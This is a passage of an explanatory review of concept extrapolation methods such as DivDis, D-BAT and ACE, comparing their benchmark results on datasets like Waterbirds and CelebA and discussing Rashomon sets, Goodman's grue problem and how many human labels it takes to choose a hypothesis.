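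The best published results were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own method, then unpublished, one of them tuned for low mix rates. Such tuning helps on this benchmark because the range stops well short of the 50% at which DivDis works best. Aligned AI chose the range because it considered a method more impressive if it needs fewer conflicting images, and it hoped eventually for one that could notice the ambiguity from a single image. That aim is sensible for a system that meets unusual cases one at a time. But Aligned AI both set the benchmark's rules and supplied the leading method, and when its researchers published ACE with others in 2025, they tested it on six other datasets.

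One reader of the announcement asked what would stop a contestant from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. The answer was that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. Another reader remarked that a company buying a safety system would want it to contain such knowledge. Aligned AI replied that HappyFaces was a toy model of a tool that would monitor systems in use and help engineers when features splintered unexpectedly.

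The same reader thought the task was closer to clustering than to handling unfamiliar data. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and find the two that match the labelled images. It could then build one classifier by adding the third cluster to "happy" and the fourth to "sad", and another by doing the reverse. The reader didn't expect this approach to perform best, since the clustering step ignores useful information in the labels. But it shows how much a method benefits from the assumption that there are exactly two features with two values each.

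### DivDis and D-BAT in 2022 and 2023

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with ordinary training and with two methods designed for incomplete correlations, Just Train Twice (JTT) and Group DRO. JTT gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and Group DRO to groups with high losses. The table shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
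|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 60.5 / 7.0 | 44.6 / 26.5 | 55.6 / 47.1 | 87.6 / 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC, open mouth and lipstick | 70.9 / 57.0 | 71.4 / 51.2 | 71.6 / 59.3 | 90.8 / 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC, attractive and smiling | 73.1 / 41.1 | 78.7 / 59.8 | 71.6 / 61.3 | 79.5 / 68.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 53.2 / 22.8 | 80.0 / 40.5 | 79.1 / 39.8 | 79.9 / 71.5 |

Random guessing would score 50% on the first three and 33.3% on the last. On Waterbirds-CC, all three other methods did worse than guessing on their worst group. JTT and Group DRO had no training examples that broke the correlation to give extra weight to, and unlike DivDis they never saw the unlabelled target images. Lee and colleagues expected them to fail and included them as simple comparisons. The MultiNLI-CC results show why the worst group matters, since JTT matched DivDis on average but scored 31 points lower on its worst group.

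In a fairer comparison, two ordinarily trained networks together reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% on Waterbirds-CC. Using target labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, so the labels helped little until the diversify stage had produced a good hypothesis to choose. An earlier method for training diverse models, from 2021, scored 33.4%. The 34.8% is surprisingly high compared with the 7.0% for a single ordinary network, probably because of some other difference between the two experiments.

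DivDis scored much lower on the standard version of CelebA, where the source data include some exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, whether developers tuned it using labels for all four groups or for average accuracy. JTT reached 81.1% with the first kind of tuning but only 40.6% with the second. On this dataset, DivDis would therefore be the better choice only for a developer who can't label the groups.

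Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with two kinds of unlabelled data. In one version, the unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the test images. In the other, they showed different objects, such as digits joined to frogs and cats when the test images showed cars and trucks. The scores below are for whichever of D-BAT's two models had the higher validation accuracy.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | D-BAT, same categories | D-BAT, other categories |
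|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Digits and clothes | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |

The coloured-digits score in the last column comes from an easier task with only five digits, on which ordinary training scored 27.1%. Changing the unlabelled data made the most difference for vehicles, where the gain over ordinary training fell from 23 points to 8. A model can learn hypotheses that classify frogs and cats differently without learning what distinguishes a car from a truck. DivDis scored over 75% on its own versions of the digit and vehicle tasks, which used unlabelled images of the right categories.

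### Hospitals and other natural data

Camelyon17 is closer to an ordinary medical problem than the benchmarks above, whose designers created or strengthened the correlation on purpose. A classifier trained on images of lymph node tissue from some hospitals has to recognise tumours in images from another. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on 455,954 labelled and 600,030 unlabelled images. It reached 90.4% accuracy at the test hospital, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled data.

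D-BAT reached 93.1%, up from 80.3% for ordinary training, when Pagliardini and colleagues used unlabelled images from the test hospital itself. With unlabelled images from a different hospital, it scored 88.8%. Lee and colleagues describe using the dataset's unlabelled *validation* images, which match the second condition, so their method's 90.4% should be compared with 88.8%. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs and doesn't show that either method is better.

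These scores are evidence that the methods can be useful on large natural datasets. They are weaker evidence about concept extrapolation, because nobody has specified which two concepts the hypotheses should represent. One hypothesis could do well at the new hospital for reasons no one has identified.

The chest X-rays allow a more specific test because the suspected shortcut, a chest drain, is known. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis to detect collapsed lungs and measured the AUC separately for patients with and without a drain. For patients without a drain, it rose from 0.717 under ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis, while for patients with one it barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank only slightly, from 0.187 to 0.165. The drain predicts the label imperfectly, so these data may not contain the kind of clean alternative hypothesis that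 DivDis is good at finding.

D-BAT's gains were also small on Office-Home, a collection of pictures in different styles of 65 kinds of household and office objects. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. D-BAT's better model scored 51.1%, against 50.4% for ordinary training.

### The 2025 comparison on Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on the standard version of Waterbirds, which keeps the exceptions that make up 5% of the source data. They trained both heads on the bird labels and measured how well one head recognised birds and the other recognised backgrounds. The numbers after ACE are its lower bounds on the mix rate.

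| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE's clearest advantage is in recognising backgrounds. DivDis found a good bird classifier, but its other head blended bird and background and recognised the background only 73% of the time. Someone who meant the labels to mark land and water would have got a poor classifier from DivDis and a good one from ACE with a bound of 0.5. The results don't clearly show which method is better on the worst group of birds. Daniels and colleagues call ACE's worst-group accuracy substantially higher in their text but comparable in the caption to their results.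 The caption fits the numbers better, since DivDis's scores varied by eight points.

In another version of the experiment, the second head learned from background labels instead of bird labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because its first model learned the background more cleanly and the second was trained to disagree with it. ACE 0.5 reached 75.6% accuracy on the worst group. With these labels, however, the developer has already named the second concept, and the source data contain enough exceptions to tell the two concepts apart.

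The results for older methods differ sharply from those their developers reported. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% for D-BAT on the same dataset, compared with 60.2% here, although the two papers' results for ordinary training are close (86.0% and 84.7%). Tuning probably explains much of the D-BAT gap, since only Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled target images to set D-BAT's weight.

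Tuning explains less of the difference for DivDis. Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% or 85.6%, depending on how they tuned it. Even the setting with the best accuracy on their source data gave 84.7%, well above the 67.7% in the later comparison. Scores on this benchmark may depend heavily on training details that vary between papers, so a difference of a few points between methods from different papers is very weak evidence that one is better.

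### Newer models and the same birds

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are still standard tests in 2026, for example in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). But the 2025 comparison seems to be the latest to include ACE, DivDis and D-BAT together. More recent work on the same data mostly uses large pretrained models and solves a different problem.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% on a version of Waterbirds where bird type and background are completely correlated in the training data. DivDis scores 82.4%. The newer method takes CLIP and SigLIP2, models pretrained on images together with text, and makes their internal representations insensitive to the background. It needs no labelled examples of birds on the wrong background, but its developers chose beforehand which feature it should ignore. If the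 labels had stood for land and water, the method would have removed the intended concept.

Other researchers state the intended concept in words. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a prompt for a vision-language model to classify the bird in a picture as a landbird or a waterbird while ignoring the background. When a developer can name the intended concept and the model already associates the name with that concept, the labels are no longer the only evidence of what the developer meant. Naming the concept removes the ambiguity for birds, but it helps less when no one has noticed the second concept, or when the name itself becomes unclear in the new situation, as "death" did after heart transplants.

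Waterbirds may also be getting too easy to test for shortcut learning. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a measure based on it because three pretrained models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the correlation between the kind of bird and the background at all. The paper doesn't explain why, but pretraining may make the kind of bird as easy to extract from a picture as the background, so that the networks no longer rely more on the background. A high score from such a model would then be weak evidence that the diversify stage helps, since ordinary training might do as well.

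### What a high score leaves open

The published scores depend on a choice between hypotheses, which each group made differently. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 target labels to pick a head. Pagliardini and colleagues used validation accuracy. Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to decide which head counted as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier.

This last procedure suits its purpose of testing whether both concepts were among the candidates, but it assumes that the disambiguate stage never makes a mistake. A developer who picked ACE's background head would classify birds only slightly better than chance. ACE's 92.8% is therefore the accuracy when the developer picks the correct head, and other experiments are needed to measure what it takes to do so.

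The designers also choose the target data. In Waterbirds-CC, the source and target images come from the same process and differ only in how often each bird appears on each background. Photographs from a real deployment would usually also differ in several unrelated ways, such as coming from a newer camera, and the heads could disagree over those differences instead.

Joined pictures are also easier because the two features occupy separate parts of the image. In natural photographs, features overlap, as a celebrity's lipstick and slightly open mouth do. The label "attractive" is also an annotator's opinion, which the person's smile may partly influence. DivDis's lower score on the attractive and smiling pair could reflect noisy labels or a real connection between the concepts as much as a failure to separate them.

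Natural photographs also contain features other than the two the benchmark scores. If all the women in the source data are blond and all the men dark-haired, then hair length and facial hair may fit the labels almost as well as hair colour and gender. A head that learned hair length would have learned an understandable concept, but it would score as a mediocre gender classifier.

Having only two features makes the search much easier. If a learner gives the same label to all images with the same combination of features, four labellings fit the source data, as with the cows and camels. If the learner also knows that half of the combinations should get each label, only the two intended concepts remain.

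Three features give eight combinations, and the source data labels only two of them. There are $\binom{6}{3}=20$ ways to split the other six evenly between the two labels, and only three of these correspond to a single feature. Another gives each image the label that matches at least two of its three features. A method that finds even splits could therefore do well on every two-feature benchmark and still return mixtures of features when there are three.

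Lee and colleagues ran one test with four features. It uses collages from a 2021 dataset, each made of a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing, and a vehicle or other object from a standard photograph collection. The four features are completely correlated in the source data. The researchers trained DivDis with four heads and recorded, for each feature, the accuracy of the head that recognised it best. The upper limits are the scores they give for a model that is given the right feature to use.

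| Feature | DivDis, four heads | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photographed object | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the best of the four heads had learned almost nothing about the photographed object.

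## Whether the methods find all the hypotheses that fit

In the collage test, DivDis missed one of the features even though it had as many heads as there were features to find. Lee and colleagues argue that a learner should cover as many as possible of the hypotheses that fit the training data. They admit that this is very hard in practice because the set of such hypotheses is enormous, even for a handful of target images.

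### A million ways to label twenty images

For $q$ labels and $n$ target images there are $q^n$ possible labellings, so two labels and 20 images give $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$. Large networks can fit even random labels, so a flexible enough network can produce any of these labellings and still fit the source data. It can even label one particular photograph of a cow on grass as a camel, because a single photograph makes up almost none of the source distribution. A network with two heads returns only two hypotheses, but Benoit and colleagues conclude that a method might need exponentially many to cover all the labellings.

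A developer needs only one hypothesis that is close to the intended labelling, but guaranteeing one can still take a very large number of hypotheses. If 90% accuracy is good enough, a hypothesis may get two of the 20 images wrong, so each hypothesis is close enough to $1+20+190=211$ labellings, including its own. To guarantee a good hypothesis whatever the developer meant, a method would have to return at least 4,970 hypotheses. With 100 images and the same accuracy standard, it would have to return at least 65 quadrillion.

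Benoit and colleagues prove that spreading hypotheses far apart does not guarantee that a smaller set will include an accurate one. For $n$ target images, there can be $2n-1$ hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the images and none is right about more than half (Proposition 2).

Four images are enough to see how this works. Let six hypotheses each get a different pair of images right, and let a seventh get all four wrong. Any two of the seven agree on at most two images, so the set is as diverse as the condition requires, but no member does better than guessing. For 20 images there are 39 such hypotheses. The proof takes them from the Hadamard code, which engineers use to correct transmission errors. (The code exists for 4 and for 20 images but not for every number, a condition that the proposition omits.)

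The proof shows only that such a set exists. It doesn't show that DivDis or D-BAT would return it, and on several benchmarks they return much better sets. But a useless set can still meet the two requirements of fitting the source labels and disagreeing. So when the methods do find the animal classifier, something besides those requirements has led them to it.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem in the mid-twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* works through his example. A gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time $t$, and all were green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue.

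Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is both green and grue, so the notes fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. For the first emerald examined after $t$, however, the green hypothesis predicts green and the grue hypothesis predicts blue. Anyone can invent endlessly many such words, each with its own prediction.

Goodman argues that whether a word's definition has to mention a time depends on the language one starts with, so the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. He uses a second word, "bleen", which means blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define our words. They would define "green" as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise. The two languages are symmetrical, so no test of grammar or meaning can pick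 out the words that are safe to use for prediction.

The classifier that reverses its background rule for photographs from the newer camera is a grue-like hypothesis, in which the camera plays the role of the time $t$. It is more complicated than the background classifier when both are described in terms of grass and sand, but it would be the simpler one for a network whose basic features already combined the ground with the sharpness of the picture. So a preference for simple hypotheses rules out the grue-like classifier only for some choices of features, and a neural network's features come from its architecture and its earlier training.

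Goodman's own solution was "entrenchment". People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so when both fit the evidence, the hypothesis that uses "green" wins. This describes how people choose their words, but it doesn't prove that the choice will turn out well. Philosophers have also disputed whether it solves the riddle. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, for instance, argues that it is inadequate.

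### Are human concepts natural for a network?

These methods don't require a general solution to Goodman's riddle, but they do need networks to learn roughly the concepts that people find natural, so that almost all of the million labellings never come up. Daniels and colleagues rely on this when they assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in regions with few examples. Lee and colleagues make a related claim, that DivDis discovers meaningful features automatically.

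Benoit and colleagues directly measure how natural a labelling is for a given kind of network. They label a set of images according to some hypothesis, train two networks on those labels from different random starting weights, and record how often the two agree about new images, which they call the agreement score. The two networks will usually agree if the labels follow a pattern that this kind of network learns easily.

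The table gives the scores and accuracy of the hypotheses that D-BAT and DivDis found without pretraining. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For Waterbirds, accuracy means worst-group accuracy.

| Labelling | CIFAR-10, agreement score | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Waterbirds, agreement score | Waterbirds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
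| Random labels on new images | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The agreement scores support half of the reply. Training does seem to discard almost all of the million labellings. Pressure to disagree could have pushed the heads into arbitrary ones, but their labels scored about as high as the human labels or higher.

The accuracy figures suggest that the patterns these networks tended to learn were mostly not the ones people had in mind. Two other architectures gave the same result on CIFAR-10, with high agreement scores and accuracies between 56% and 60%. Earlier, Andrei Atanov, a member of the same team, and others had searched for labellings of CIFAR-10 with high agreement scores. They found many, which were quite different from each other and from any human category.

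A defender of the reply could fairly discount the CIFAR-10 result, because the "human" labels there split the ten categories into two arbitrary groups of five, and nobody has a concept that groups animals and vehicles that way. The Waterbirds result is harder to dismiss, since people do recognise the difference between landbirds and waterbirds.

But those networks had been trained on only a few thousand photographs. When Benoit and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the worst-group accuracy of DivDis on Waterbirds rose from 28.9% to 81.3%, and that of D-BAT from 25.3% to 59.1%. The agreement scores hardly changed, at 0.86 for both methods. The heads still learned easy patterns, but pretraining changed which ones they learned.

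This is good evidence that the methods can work, but weaker evidence that human concepts are natural for any capable learner. People chose the categories in ImageNet, and dozens of them are kinds of bird. Pretraining on these labels gives a network a history of using human categories, much like the history of use that entrenches "green". Pretraining without labels, in which a network learns from the pictures alone, is a better test of the reply. Benoit and colleagues tried five such networks on Waterbirds-CC. With DivDis, their worst-group accuracies ranged from 11% to 49%, compared with 70.5% for the best network pretrained on labels.

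Newer networks may do better. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* found no sign of the Waterbirds shortcut in models including DINOv2, which also learned without labels. If larger networks trained without human labels keep separating birds from backgrounds, the natural-concepts reply will look stronger, at least for objects people can point at.

Even then, the heads could disagree about unrelated features, as Daniels and colleagues concede, and their assumption about low-density regions doesn't prevent it. If photographs from the two cameras form separate clusters, the gap between the clusters also contains few examples, so the loss rewards a boundary there too. The penalty they suggest for representing source and target images differently would make it harder for the heads to classify by camera, but a strong penalty could also remove information that separates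 the two concepts. Only the target data contain cows on sand, so a network that represents both the animal and the ground correctly must represent the two datasets differently, and it can't satisfy the penalty completely without losing some of that information.

### Changing the network

If the network's biases strongly influence which hypotheses a method finds, changing the network should change the results. Benoit and colleagues tested this with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. They had each method learn two hypotheses and measured the accuracy of DivDis's better hypothesis and D-BAT's second one.

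The table shows six of the ten. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining without labels. The Waterbirds-CC figures are worst-group accuracies and the Office-Home figures are average accuracies, all in percent.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis |
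|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0 | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5 | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9 |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 / 36.1 / 49.4 | 25.2 / 27.1 / 28.3 |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7 | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 / 55.5 / 38.9 | 61.2 / 61.9 / 47.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2 / 47.6 / 11.2 | 55.5 / 61.6 / 10.3 |

Replacing the best network with the second best lowered DivDis's score by 21 points on Waterbirds-CC and 15 on Office-Home, and D-BAT's by about 10 and 17 points. No network was best on both datasets. The transformer pretrained on labels was clearly the best for Office-Home, but with DivDis it scored only 22.7% on Waterbirds-CC, compared with 70.5% for the ResNet50 pretrained the same way.

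Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which network would work best. The MAE transformer was the most accurate network on ImageNet but was far from the best choice on either dataset. The DINO transformer ranked third on ImageNet, but DivDis failed with it on both datasets.

On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered much more than training several hypotheses. Under ordinary training, moving from the ResNet50 with ImageNet labels to the corresponding transformer added almost 18 points. D-BAT then added another three, but DivDis did worse than ordinary training with both networks. On Waterbirds-CC, however, D-BAT and DivDis more than doubled the ResNet50's score. Training several hypotheses seems to help most when there is one strong shortcut to avoid and the network already represents the alternative well.

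In Benoit and colleagues' tests, DivDis's best score on Waterbirds-CC was 12 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported with two heads. Benoit and colleagues turned off the random alterations of training images that DivDis normally uses, and Lee and colleagues had built their own copy of Waterbirds instead of using the standard one. Either difference could account for part of the gap.

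### The network and the unlabelled images together

The experiments with different mix rates showed that performance depends on the unlabelled images as well as the network, so a developer may not be able to find one good network and use it everywhere. Benoit and colleagues therefore built an experiment in which changing only the unlabelled images reverses which network does better.

They used D-BAT on CIFAR-10 and compared ResNet18, a small convolutional network, with a fully connected network. The intended labels put planes, cars, birds, cats and deer in one group and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in the other. They also took two labellings from the earlier search, one that fully connected networks learn more easily than ResNets do and one that ResNets learn more easily than fully connected networks do. Each kind of network learns its own easy labelling more readily than the intended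 one. The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agree, so all three fit it completely.

D-BAT's first model should then learn whichever labelling is easiest for its architecture, and the second model has to disagree with the first. In one set of unlabelled images, the intended labels were always the opposite of the fully connected network's easy labelling and matched the ResNet's half the time. In the other set, the two networks' roles were reversed.

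| Unlabelled images on which the intended labels always oppose | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| the fully connected network's easy labelling | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| the ResNet's easy labelling | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well when disagreeing with its own first guess led to the intended answer, and otherwise did little better than chance. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed the unlabelled images from one set to the other, accuracy changed roughly linearly. A transformer paired with a ResNet showed a similar pattern.

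The researchers chose the data to produce this reversal, so we can't infer from it how often something like it happens by accident. They tested only D-BAT. They expect DivDis to behave similarly, but found that its loss and joint training made such a targeted experiment hard to design. To choose the right network, a developer would need to know how its first guess relates to the intended concept, which is what the method was supposed to find out.

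### Adding more heads

When a method misses a hypothesis, the natural response is to ask it for more. Benoit and colleagues tried this with the second-best network for each method and dataset, to see whether extra hypotheses could close the gap to the best network. The table shows the accuracy of the best hypothesis found so far.

| Dataset and method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
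| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

None of the changes comes close to closing a gap of 10 to 20 points. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%, well below the second.

D-BAT's formula suggests one reason. With two labels, three models can't all disagree about the same image. Suppose that the first two are fully confident and give different answers about a cow on sand, and that the third gives probability $p$ to the first model's answer. Its average agreement with the two is

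$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-p)-\tfrac12\ln p,$$

which is lowest at $p=\tfrac12$. If both earlier models correctly call a cow on grass a cow, the same term pushes the third towards "camel". So once the first two models have learned the background and the animal, the disagreement term rewards a third model for being undecided about the unusual images and wrong about the ordinary ones. Office-Home has 65 labels, which leaves more room to disagree, and there D-BAT's later models did about as well as its second.

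DivDis can train many more heads because they share a backbone, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC fell as the number of heads grew towards 64. With 64 heads, the loss is an average over 2,016 pairs. Benoit and colleagues' preliminary explanation is that training no longer minimises this average well when there are more than about eight heads, and they suggest that penalising the most similar pair might work better. Their result shows that adding heads to the existing methods doesn't help, but not whether another loss could make use of them.

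Lee and colleagues had been much more hopeful. A toy experiment suggested to them that, with enough heads, DivDis can sufficiently cover the set of hypotheses that fit. They returned to the points in a square and trained DivDis with 20 heads, each of which could only draw a straight line. Together, the heads spanned the whole range of lines that separate the two source groups, including the diagonal that ordinary training finds. In a three-dimensional version, DivDis's heads relied on different coordinates, while separately trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the three.

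The experiment does show that the loss can spread heads across a set of hypotheses. The heads could cover this set because the hypotheses were restricted to straight lines in a plane. If the lines pass through the centre of the square, those that fit the source data differ only in their angle, which can vary by 90 degrees. Twenty evenly spaced lines would be less than five degrees apart, so any other line that fits would be very close to one of them.

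The restriction also shrinks the count of labellings. A straight line can divide 20 points in a plane into two labelled groups in at most

$$2\left[1+19+\binom{19}{2}\right]=382$$

ways, instead of 1,048,576. For photographs, the same restriction does almost nothing. DivDis's heads are linear there too, but a ResNet50 passes each of them a list of 2,048 numbers per image. In that many dimensions, a linear head can divide up to 2,049 images in every possible way, unless their features happen to line up. Fitting several thousand source photographs narrows this down, but training can also change the features themselves. The toy result and the failures on photographs are therefore compatible, and the photographs are much closer to the cases for which people want these methods.

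### Measuring the set of models that fit

The set of all good models for a task is also called a Rashomon set. Researchers who study Rashomon sets try to list or measure the whole set, usually considering performance on a single distribution. Lee and colleagues describe their own set as an extension of this idea to unlabelled target data.

For simple kinds of model, finding nearly all the hypotheses that fit is a realistic goal. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse decision trees, which classify inputs through a short series of tests. Even for these, listing every tree that fits takes immense memory and computing time, but the paper's algorithm approximates the full set with far less of both and regularly recovers almost all of it.

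Related methods mostly handle tabular data, such as loan applications. Unlike photographs, tables come with features that someone has already named, which solves much of Goodman's problem before the search begins. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes its method as the first to approximate a Rashomon set for computer vision, but it covers only one interpretable type of network.

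Some researchers estimate the size of the set without listing its members. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that the size grows as $B^N$ for $N$ cases, where $B$ depends on the tolerance, meaning how far a model may fall short of the best one. At a tolerance of 0.02, $B$ was between 1.17 and 1.32 on three tabular datasets. For 20 cases that gives 23 to 258 possibilities, and for 100 cases about 7 million to 1 trillion. When nothing constrains the labels, $B=2$, which gives the million labellings of 20 target images. Evidence about how well models perform on the cases shrinks the set a great deal, but the set still grows exponentially with the number of cases.

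For ordinary neural networks, *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) calls finding every model in the Rashomon set computationally infeasible. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls computing the set exactly generally intractable. Both papers instead use an "empirical" Rashomon set, a limited collection of good models that stands in for the full set. In the second paper, this collection contains only the models that particular training procedures reach.

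The second paper also distinguishes between how many good models there are, how much their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different input features. Concept extrapolation needs models that rely on different features. The number of models is a poor measure of this, because a thousand networks with different weights could all classify by the background.

Developers also can't rely on validation scores to find the best model in such a collection. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined empirical sets of models for medical images and found that accuracy differed by up to 16% within a single set. Models that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images, and vice versa.

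Nobody can currently check whether DivDis, D-BAT or ACE has found every concept that fits a set of photographs. Outside a benchmark, the developer and the person choosing between hypotheses see only those that the particular network, its pretraining and the unlabelled images made easy to find.

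## Choosing a hypothesis with a few human labels

In the disambiguate stage of DivDis, a person supplies the information that the source labels lack. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

In active querying, the program scores every target image by how much the heads' predictions differ,

$$\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to "cow". A person labels the few images with the highest scores, and the developer keeps the head that got the most of them right. With an animal head and a background head, the highest scores go to cows on sand and camels on grass.

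In random querying, a person labels a random selection of target images. Some of these labels are wasted on images the heads agree on. But the person can do the labelling before training, because the selection doesn't depend on the heads.

The remaining option needs no target labels. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to a source image that joined a digit to a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the labels were about vehicles could pick the right head from that one image. A program could make the same comparison using object outlines that people have already drawn for datasets such as ImageNet.

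An advantage of heat maps is that nobody has to judge an unfamiliar case. However, a heat map shows which part of an image a head relies on, but not what the head has learned about that part. It would distinguish an animal classifier from a background classifier, but probably not a classifier for hair colour from one for hair length.

### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC with 4 to 128 labelled target images, and compared it with two methods that train on the labelled images instead of using them to choose a head. One adds examples of the missing combinations, such as waterbirds on land, to ordinary training. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains an ordinary model and then retrains its last layer on a small set in which every combination is equally common. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both methods with 128 labels.

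Choosing between two heads takes a single yes-or-no answer, while retraining a layer means setting many weights, so we should expect a big difference. The comparison is also unequal because DivDis had seen unlabelled target images during training and the other methods had not. The result shows that unlabelled images can replace many labels, but it doesn't show that selection is a better use of labels in general. Lee and colleagues gained almost nothing when they used labels to choose between two ordinarily trained networks.

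On the images that join digits to vehicles, active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying needed about 32. The "human" labels in all these experiments came from the datasets, so the experiments measure how many labels the method needs, not how well people can provide them.

### How many labels a choice takes

When there are only two possible labels and two heads disagree about an image, exactly one head is right. If one of the heads is always right, one correct label for such an image is enough to identify it. Labeling images on which the heads agree doesn't help to choose between them, because both heads are right or both are wrong.

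Now suppose that 10% of labels are wrong. A single label then picks the wrong head 10% of the time. With three labels on disputed images, the majority is wrong if two or three of the labels are, which has a probability of

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028.$$

With five labels the figure falls to 0.9%, and with 16, the DivDis default, it falls to about one in 30,000. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, so asking the same person about the same blurred photograph five times would not reduce the error.

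A head's mistakes have the same effect as wrong labels, which may explain why random querying needed as many as 32 labels. Suppose the better head recognises the vehicle 75% of the time, and the other head classifies by the digit and is right half the time. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about half of the images, and the better head is right on about three quarters of those. A random sample of 32 images would then be enough to identify the better head about 98% of the time. One well-chosen image can work as well if the better head is more reliable where both heads are very confident.

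The number of labels that random querying needs depends on the mix rate. If the heads disagree on 10% of target images, a person has to label ten images on average to reach one that helps choose between the heads, and a random sample of 16 has a 19% chance of containing no such image.

Lee and colleagues give a general bound for random labels. Let $N$ be the number of heads, $\Delta$ the difference in target error between the best head and the next best, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of picking the wrong head. Then

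$$m=\frac{2\,(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough. The proof rests on the fact that the best head still comes out ahead if every head's measured error is within $\Delta/2$ of its true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can stray, bounds the chance that any one head breaks this condition, and adding up the chances for all $N$ heads gives the formula.

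The table applies the bound to two heads and a 5% risk of error. It assumes that the intended head is perfect and the other is wrong on every disputed image, so $\Delta$ equals the mix rate. In this easy case, one labeled disputed image is enough to choose between the heads, and the middle column shows how many random labels give a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Mix rate | Labels for a 95% chance of a disputed image | Labels according to the bound |
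|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 877 |
| 0.01 | 299 | about 88,000 |

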